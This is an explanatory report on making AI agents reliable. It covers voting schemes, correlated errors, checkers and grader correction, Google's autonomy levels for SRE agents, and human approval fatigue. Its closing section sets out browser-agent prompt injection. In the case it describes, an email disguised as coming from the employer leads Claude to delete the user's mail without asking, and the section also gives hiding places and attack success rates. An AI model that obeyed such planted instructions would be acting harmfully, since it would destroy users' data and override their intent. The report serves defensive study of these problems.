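Zhao avoids the problem with repeated runs. If a task's failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour version twice is exactly as likely as completing a two-hour version once. This remains true when easy and hard tasks are mixed, because both one-hour runs share the same task's difficulty. If the failure rate rises during a task, completing the two-hour version is less likely than completing two one-hour runs, and if it falls, more likely.

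In METR's records of individual runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising rate. But in the newer release, the evidence of a rise disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao counted only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which can't be established from these data.

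Sinha and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making every step the same. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate per step rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the models made more new mistakes as the number of wrong totals increased. This also happened with larger models, but largely not with models that reason in writing before they answer. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

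So the error rate per step depends on the model, the task and what the model has already written. A developer can control that last factor by giving each step to a fresh call that sees none of the earlier steps.

### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to its limit using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

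The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt.

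For every move, MAKER runs the same query several times and counts each reply as a vote. It stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. (This k is unrelated to the k in pass^k.) Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

MAKER also discards suspicious replies before counting them. Ordinary software rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, such as a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues found that a formatting mistake often meant the reasoning had gone wrong too, so they threw malformed replies away and asked again. Many developers would try to repair them instead, as Honeycomb did with its queries.

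### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead and contains n wrong votes must contain n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Changing every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k).

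The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Each sequence that the right answer wins can be paired with one that it loses in this way, so the right answer is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. One of the two answers eventually gets k ahead, so:

P(right answer wins) = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players with k coins each bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. To complete s steps, the right answer has to win every vote:

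P(no errors in s steps) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If each vote is 99% accurate and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. Over 1,048,575 steps, that gives 1.08 expected errors and a 34% chance of none. Requiring a lead of four reduces the rate to about once in 96 million steps.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors at 99% accuracy per vote | At 99.9% accuracy |
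|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | Almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead, k, by one vote allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The average number of votes per step rises much more slowly, and is about 4.1 for a lead of four.

Voting is cheap only because the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, nearly every reply would contain a mistake, and finding a few that agreed would take a huge number of replies. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the whole task would cost about 17,000 times as much as with one move per call.

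### The million-step run

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random steps to estimate what the run would cost with each. A model that makes more mistakes needs more votes, which can outweigh a lower price per token. For this reason, OpenAI's cheapest model, gpt-4.1-nano, would have cost more overall than gpt-4.1-mini. o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but its higher price would also have made it more expensive overall than gpt-4.1-mini. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, but its hosting service was less dependable. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, which they say saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models.

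They set the lead at three, the smallest lead that gave at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula above, gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was therefore between about 0.02% and 0.36%. The rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased. Each step needed at least three votes, so the full puzzle took at least 3.1 million calls. MAKER solved it without an error.

One success doesn't show how often the system would succeed, but the record of votes is more informative. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts, so the first three rounds accounted for nearly all the cost. Discarding long replies was also worthwhile, because replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model repeatedly listed a disk as free to move when another disk was on top of it,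 then went back and forth about the rules until it ran out of tokens.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg read 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In some replies the model mistook 14, the first number, for the top disk and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies put disk 13 in two different places in the list, so MAKER counted them as two different answers. The right answer won, but this split in the wrong votes may have helped it.

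### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of getting reliable results from unreliable parts is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work if each of its basic parts sometimes gave the wrong output. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an outside accident, three decades before Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. According to lecture slides by Leverentz and Thomas (2018), von Neumann's work showed that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

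One of the parts that von Neumann studied was a majority organ, which outputs whatever most of its inputs say. But this part can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives the failure rate of a system in which three agents answer and a voter combines their answers:

system failure = V + (1 − V) × F

V is the probability that the voter fails, and F is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail. If the agents fail independently 1% of the time, F is about 0.03%. If V is 0.1%, the system fails about 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the voter. Adding more agents can't bring the rate below 0.1%. Von Neumann's solution was multiplexing, in which a bundle of lines carries each signal so that no single part determines it.

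MAKER hardly has this problem, because its voter is ordinary code that checks whether two short lists are identical. Code like that can't count votes on a legal summary, since no two summaries would match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which answers mean the same thing, but the voter would then make mistakes of its own.

### When errors aren't independent

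Voting also relies on the assumption that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. Engineers tested this assumption long before language models, because some had proposed making software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

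Across a million random tests, six of the 27 programs never failed and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, the chance of seeing even one such input in the whole experiment would have been less than one in a billion. The students had worked separately but still made related mistakes, probably because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When the researchers asked which parts had caused the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

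Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied the same question using 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

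Models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

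How much this matters depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote included weaker models and a team might not know beforehand which model is best. Still, on 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer, and the vote didn't always select it.

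A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why adding voters stops helping. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the share that are right is:

p(1 − p) ÷ N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets also appeared in the discussion of regressions, where it made related test tasks less informative. As N grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.2, any number of voters gives no more information than five independent ones.

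Claims about voting can therefore be much too optimistic. Patel and colleagues calculate that five agents with a 5% error rate would produce a wrong majority only 0.11% of the time if their errors were independent. If all five agents shared a fifth of those errors, the majority would be wrong at least 1% of the time.

A single bad step can make a long task fail. Suppose that on one step out of a million, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy hardly changes, so a test on a random sample of steps would almost certainly miss the problem. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the right answer wins that step only 16% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten reduces this to 2%, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often.

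Meyerson and colleagues checked for correlated errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and found none that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence, because at one error in 1,000, each run would have contained only about ten errors, and ten errors without a repeat are compatible with a repeat rate of up to about 26%. In the full run, there were more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than chance would explain, especially when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired malformed ones. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, had argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

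The puzzle and the law exam probably gave such different results because they produce different kinds of errors. Most of gpt-4.1-mini's mistakes on the puzzle seem to have been random slips, which another attempt usually avoids, but a model that misunderstands a law will misunderstand it again when asked again. For errors that repeat, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes. Rewording might have helped at step 10,241, where the order of a list caused the confusion, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

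### How much the puzzle proves

Meyerson and colleagues say they used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether a system built on language models could carry out a very long series of steps. The puzzle suits this test because its length is easy to adjust and the right answer to every step is known. Nobody needs a language model to solve it, since a few lines of ordinary code do so perfectly with very little computation.

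That is a fair defense of the experiment, but the known algorithm also made the task easier in ways that matter for other uses. The researchers put the strategy in the prompt, so the model never had to plan. They knew in advance where one step ended and the next began. A short list contained everything needed for the next call, and each step had exactly one right answer. An agent fixing a bug in a large program usually has none of these advantages. It has to work out the steps itself, and an early mistake may not become apparent until much later. If the plan is wrong, voting on each step only helps the system carry out the wrong plan accurately.

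On real tasks, an agent can often notice a mistake and correct it, whereas MAKER could not undo a wrong move after the vote. The formula for compounding errors therefore overestimates how often many agents fail, and a system that can test its work as it goes may not need a vote on every step.

Meyerson and colleagues began to address the planning problem by having agents also propose and vote on ways to split a task. This version of the system multiplied two five-digit numbers without error once k was large enough, and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. But multiplication, like the puzzle, has a known algorithm. The researchers say it is still an open question which important tasks can't be split up this way.

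### Checking instead of voting

Some answers can be checked exactly, which makes voting unnecessary. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the argument looks or how many agents agree with it.

Two enormous proofs in 2026 relied on this. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple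 groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite groups in algebra. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents took 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

The agents must have made a great many mistakes along the way, but those mistakes only slowed the work. If the checker rejects a step, an agent tries again, and the finished proof is equally sound whether the step took two attempts or 2,000. Voting needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, whereas an exact checker only needs it to turn up occasionally. A model that succeeds once in 100 independent attempts is useless in a vote but will get past the checker after about 100 attempts on average. Correlated errors can make the search longer, but they can't make the checker accept a false step.

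The weak point is the formal statement, because a checker can't verify that it means what people think it means. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof of a few lines that doesn't prove Fermat's theorem. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, though this is far less work than reading the proof. It is easier for Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line, than for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

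### What an imperfect checker lets through

Few tasks have an exact checker. A team may have only tests that cover most of a program's behavior, or a language model that reviews the work. Incorrect verification was one of the more common failure modes in MAST's catalogue of agent failures, and a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers changes the calculation a lot.

Let c be the share of attempts that are correct, and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct attempt, then:

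share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − c)f ÷ [c + (1 − c)f]

Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 200 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 4% of the accepted answers are wrong, which a team that calls its checker 99% accurate might not expect. For 99.9% of accepted answers to be correct, the checker could accept only about 0.025% of wrong attempts.

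The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises as tasks get harder. If only 2% of attempts are correct, a third of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker is as good as before. A team therefore can't judge how far to trust the system on hard tasks from a false acceptance rate measured on easy ones.

A second checker would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If two independent checkers each accept 1% of wrong attempts, adding the second cuts the share of wrong answers in the 20% example from 4% to 0.04%. But two language models may well accept the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades another against its own answers marks their shared mistakes as correct, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. A second checker of a different kind, such as a test that runs the program, is likely to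 help more.

Repeated attempts are also dangerous when a task is impossible. Any answer the checker accepts is then wrong, and an agent that keeps trying will probably get one accepted eventually, just as it can get past a restriction that sometimes fails. A team should therefore limit the number of attempts and send the task to a person when the agent reaches the limit.

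## How Google decides what its operations agents may do alone

An agent that repairs live services has no exact checker, like those used for proofs, to reject a bad step before it does harm, and a wrong repair can make an outage worse. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the company decides which repairs its agents may make without asking a person.

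When monitoring software detects a fault in a service such as Gmail, it alerts the engineer on call. The engineer looks for the cause and chooses a mitigation, an action that stops the harm to users, such as undoing a release or moving traffic away from faulty machines. A permanent fix can wait. Google tracks mean time to mitigate because, as Google Cloud points out, every minute of degraded service uses up error budget. In the Google podcast *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria says that engineers typically take three or four minutes just to get to their desks. If a service with a 99.9% monthly target is completely down, those minutes use 7% to 9% of its budget.

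### Five levels of autonomy

Google defines the levels by which parts of the job a person still does.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Directs a repair with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1. Assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| 3. High autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
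| 4. Full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Agents that make repairs start at Level 2. They move up only for specific, well-defined tasks, and only after sustained, statistically significant success on cases whose answers human experts have verified. An agent might therefore add machines to an overloaded service on its own but still need approval to undo a release.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the required success rate or number of cases. By the rule of three, an agent would have to handle about 300 independent cases of each task without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it is right at least 99% of the time.

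Google's main repair agent, AI Operator, works at Level 3 for minor incidents and at Level 2 for critical operations. When Google recorded the podcast, its agents still needed a person's permission for any change to a live service.

### One repair from alert to verification

Suppose a service runs in five cells, or groups of machines, and one cell starts returning errors. AI Operator receives the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. It finds that the errors began just after a change in that cell and proposes draining the cell, which means sending its traffic to the other four.

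AI Operator can't drain the cell itself, so it sends a request to Actus, the control system that handles all agents' changes to live services. Actus offers a limited list of tools, fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan. It then does a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything. If each cell is at 70% of its capacity, draining one raises the others to 87.5%, which is safe. At a busy hour, with each cell at 85%, draining one would spread the outage because the others would need to run at 106%.

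Actus also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. Google's risk assessment takes account of current releases, other incidents, the time of day and how much of the service's error budget remains. If the risk is too high for Level 3, Actus downgrades the request to Level 2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

The paper doesn't explain how much weight the error budget gets, and a low budget isn't always a reason to wait. If an outage uses 2% of the monthly budget per minute and approval takes five minutes, waiting uses 10% of the budget. If the repair has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong repair would use another 50%, acting at once uses 2.5% on average. Waiting makes more sense when a mistake could be much worse than the outage.

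After the change, Actus checks whether it took effect, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert persists, the agent investigates again. If the agent can't find the cause, or the incident is outside its limits, it passes the case to an engineer with a record of what it has tried. Engineers can also use a "red button" to pause every agent action or revoke Level 3 everywhere.

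These checks could all miss something, so Google also requires that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever calls it. This limits the severity of a mistake, as separate databases did at Replit. In the companion post *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser add that agents need manual or automated backups and that continuity plans must allow for AI failures.

### What the published results measure

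Papapanagiotou and colleagues report two reductions in mean time to mitigate. The first was a 10% reduction with a tool that suggests a likely cause and ways to check it. Google measured it in an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the tool, so the tool probably caused the improvement.

The second reduction, roughly 44%, comes from dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for each incident. It applies only to incidents the dashboards support, and the paper doesn't describe a comparison group. If those incidents were easier to begin with, the dashboards may not account for the whole reduction. Anomaly detection also increased the number of findings by 195%, but a finding isn't necessarily correct or useful.

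Both tools help engineers, who still make the decisions. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but neither the paper nor the companion post gives an error rate for its autonomous repairs. Even a large fall in mean time to mitigate wouldn't reveal that rate, because an agent could shorten most incidents and still cause a few new ones.

### Bronze, silver and gold test data

Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's investigation, and ordinary software checks that the final repair exactly matches the known answer. "Roll back" counts only if the agent also names the right program and version.

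The known answers, or labels, come in three grades. Automatic rules produce the bronze labels. Software also produces the silver labels, but Google calibrates them against gold labels and requires a minimum quality. Human experts verify the gold labels, including a sample chosen to cover many kinds of incident.

Gold labels are scarce. Haria says Google might have 1,000 incidents a day and not know what the engineer did to fix 99% of them. The logs an agent would need may also disappear after 20 or 30 days, so Google can't keep testing new versions of the agent on the same incidents.

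Google now collects labels during incidents. When an engineer reports that the problem is under control, the system suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but an engineer who accepts a wrong suggestion out of habit puts a mistake into the gold data.

Even exact matching can misgrade a repair. If the label is to undo the release and the agent adds machines instead, the software marks the repair wrong even when it would have worked as well. The software also accepts a bad repair when a bronze label is wrong and the agent makes the same mistake.

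### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A team can correct a pass rate if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The passes consist of correct answers that the grader recognizes and wrong answers that it misses:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

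Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 90% of an agent's answers. The share of answers that are actually correct is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.70 ÷ 0.75, which is 93.3%. At that rate, 1,400 of 1,500 answers are correct. The grader passes 1,330 of those and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, which is 1,350 answers, or 90%.

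The agent is better than its score here because it makes so few mistakes that the grader wrongly passes less of its work than it wrongly fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the same grader can overrate a weak system and underrate a strong one. With this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is 80%. An agent that is right half the time would score 57.5%.

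The corrected estimate is less certain than the raw score for two reasons. Dividing by 0.75 makes any error in the observed rate a third larger, and the team has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If n is the number of graded answers, and people have also labeled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers to test the grader, the variance is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

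Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labels each for correct and wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the raw score. Grading a million answers would reduce it only to about 5.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty. Dividing the same 200 labels into about 164 correct answers and 36 wrong ones reduces the margin to 5.0 points.

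If people instead graded 200 random answers from the agent and the team ignored the model's grades, the margin would be only 3.5 points. The correction therefore saves work mainly if the team can reuse the grader's error rates for later versions. It can also be worthwhile for a single version if the grader is very accurate. Lee and colleagues tried seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between answers, and found that none was accurate enough for this. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

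### How accurate model graders are

The rate at which a grader agrees with people doesn't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and human raters agreed on 88% of their grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the model accepted 62.1% because it was stricter about incomplete ones. The model accepted 85% of the answers the raters accepted (its sensitivity) and rejected about 97% of those they rejected (its specificity).

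*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the opposite in feedback on high school students' programs. The graders recognized over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. At exactly 96% and 25%, a system that was right half the time would appear right 85.5% of the time. The denominator in the correction would be 0.21, so a one-point error in the observed rate would cause an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

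Model graders are more accurate when they know what to look for. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a model notes on what each task required, and its agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.92. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into a support agent's runs. A model that read only the request and the final reply couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of those faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Both results support Google's choice to grade the investigation against verified examples.

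Asking the grader several times helps much less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, any number of votes provides about as much information as 1.05 independent ones.

A grader can also detect a problem without its output being used. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automatic release gate reported none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. But the gate didn't use the grader's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The correction can't help here, because a gate that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, which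 makes the correction's denominator zero.

### Error rates that change from one agent to another

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's error rates can differ a lot between the models it judges. On biology questions, the same grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Applying the grader's error rates on one model to the other can produce a seemingly confident result that the worse model is better.

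A grader's accuracy may also depend on the length of the agent's run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders of web agents. The graders' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest. Length may not be the cause, since longer runs probably differ in other ways, but a team that measured its grader on short, routine incidents could still badly misjudge an agent working on long ones.

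The remedy is to have people check a random sample of each agent's runs. Suppose the grader passes 900 out of 1,000 runs, and people check 100 at random and find six that it wrongly passed and two that it wrongly failed. The grader is about four points too generous, so the estimated true pass rate is 86%. Ameur and colleagues tested a more efficient version of this method in a simulation with four agents. It kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points for every agent. Reusing a single correction produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

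They also simulated 200 series of runs, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run. In almost half of the series, the interval missed the true rate at some point. A team that promotes an agent on the first day its results look good enough will therefore promote some agents by luck. The team should fix the number of cases in advance or use a wider interval designed for repeated checks.

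### Making autonomy depend on the agent's own budget

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose giving each agent an error budget for its decisions and adjusting its autonomy as it uses that budget:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

a(t) = g(B remaining at time t)

SLO is the service level objective, N is the number of decisions in the period, and B is the number of failures permitted. Failures include invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns. The agent's autonomy at time t is a(t), and g can be any rule that never gives an agent more autonomy when it has less budget left. For example, with a 99% target and 10,000 decisions, B is 100. A company might allow Level 3 while more than 50 of the permitted failures remain, Level 2 from 50 down to 10, and Level 1 below that.

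Google's gate depends on the service's error budget, which anything can use up. If a cut cable has exhausted that budget, Google has a reason to be cautious even with an agent that has never made a mistake, whereas the CASE formula would let the agent keep its autonomy. If an agent makes several bad repairs to a service with plenty of budget left, the CASE formula restricts the agent, but the service's budget gives Google little reason to. Google does consider an agent's record when deciding whether to promote it, so a company could sensibly use both budgets.

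Telukunta and colleagues believe they are the first to state a mechanism that makes autonomy depend on the remaining budget. The general idea is a little older. In April, Microsoft (2026) released a toolkit for governing agents that it says includes error budgets and circuit breakers. Claw Times reports, citing Microsoft, that the toolkit restricts an agent when its safety indicator falls below 99%. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar rule for coding agents, which would automatically lose a level of autonomy if tests or production evidence showed a decline. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) would also limit autonomy according to money and how much attention people can spare.

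The three studies in *The CASE Framework* cover past incidents, available tools and current deployments, and none tests whether the formula reduces failures. The formula would work badly in at least two situations.

One problem is slow feedback. Suppose the agent in the example makes 500 decisions a day, and an update raises its error rate to 5%, or 25 mistakes a day. If people take a week to discover each mistake, the agent uses up its budget in four days, but the records don't show this until day 11, when it has made 275 mistakes. A poor grader causes a similar problem. If it catches only a quarter of mistakes, the recorded budget lasts four times as long, which gives the agent more autonomy.

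The other is rare, severe failure. An agent that deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 decisions uses only 1% of this budget, and before the first deletion it may have a full budget and the most autonomy. Giving severe failures more weight helps only after the first one, so the company still needs fixed limits on what the agent can do. Telukunta and colleagues' other controls include narrow permissions and approval for high-risk actions.

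### People who approve by habit

When an agent has used most of its budget, the CASE formula moves it toward human review, much as Google's gate downgrades a risky request. Both methods depend on the reviewer noticing a bad proposal.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. A test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing manual review with the classifier, but the decline during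 a session fits the "approval fatigue" it describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

If Google's engineers were no more attentive than those testers, downgrading an agent to Level 2 would still let through about 86% of its bad repairs. The engineers may well do better, since they are specialists who get requests about live incidents. But a budget that sends them more requests as the agent gets worse could tire them just when they need to be most careful. In the example with 500 decisions a day, spending five minutes reviewing each one would take almost 42 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts.

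Telukunta and colleagues argue that unaided human oversight can't keep up with large numbers of agents, and they want companies to measure how much reviewers can handle before deploying more agents. Human review is therefore an odd fallback unless the company also reduces the number of decisions to review. When an agent's error budget runs low, it would often be safer to remove its permission to make changes but still let it investigate.

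People seem to pay more attention when they are judging something substantial. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is a reason to ask an engineer to approve a whole repair, along with its dry run, rather than a series of commands. A company can also measure how many bad proposals its reviewers catch by inserting a few known bad ones and blocking them from taking effect.

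Reviewers also need enough practice to recognize a bad repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that can't scale, and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. In the podcast, Haria worries that engineers won't learn from outages if an agent handles them all. That concern seems especially relevant to Google's gate, because it sends people the requests it classifies as too risky for an agent to handle alone.

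## Browser agents attacked through the pages they read

The failures in the earlier cases were accidental, but a browser agent also faces people who want it to fail. They use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in the text of a page so that the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Error budgets handle these attacks badly because a budget is based on the failure rate in ordinary use, and an attacker can deliberately raise that rate.

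### How the attack works

A browser agent such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms, using the accounts the user is already logged in to. If the user asks it to draft replies to the morning's emails, the software puts the request and the text of the emails into one input, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. Training makes the model better at this, but the design of a language model does not enforce the distinction.

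Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an attack that worked in the company's own tests in August 2025. Testers sent an email that seemed to come from the user's employer. It asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

The user may have no chance to spot the instruction. The testers also hid instructions in invisible form fields, in web addresses and in tab titles. A successful attack produces no error message, and the agent may still draft the replies the user wanted.

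### The published success rates

Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browser agent since the pilot. In this table, "model alone" means the model without the software that screens pages or checks actions.

| Published | Attempts per test case | Attacks | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | Not stated | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
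| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 100 | Adaptive program that combines known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, general release, Opus 5 | Not stated | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | 10 | Fixed attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguards changed too. The pilot used the first set of mitigations for the agent's autonomous mode. By November, Anthropic had improved the classifiers that scan web content for injections. In both 2026 tests, software called probes looked for injections in what the model read, and a second layer blocked actions that didn't match the user's request.

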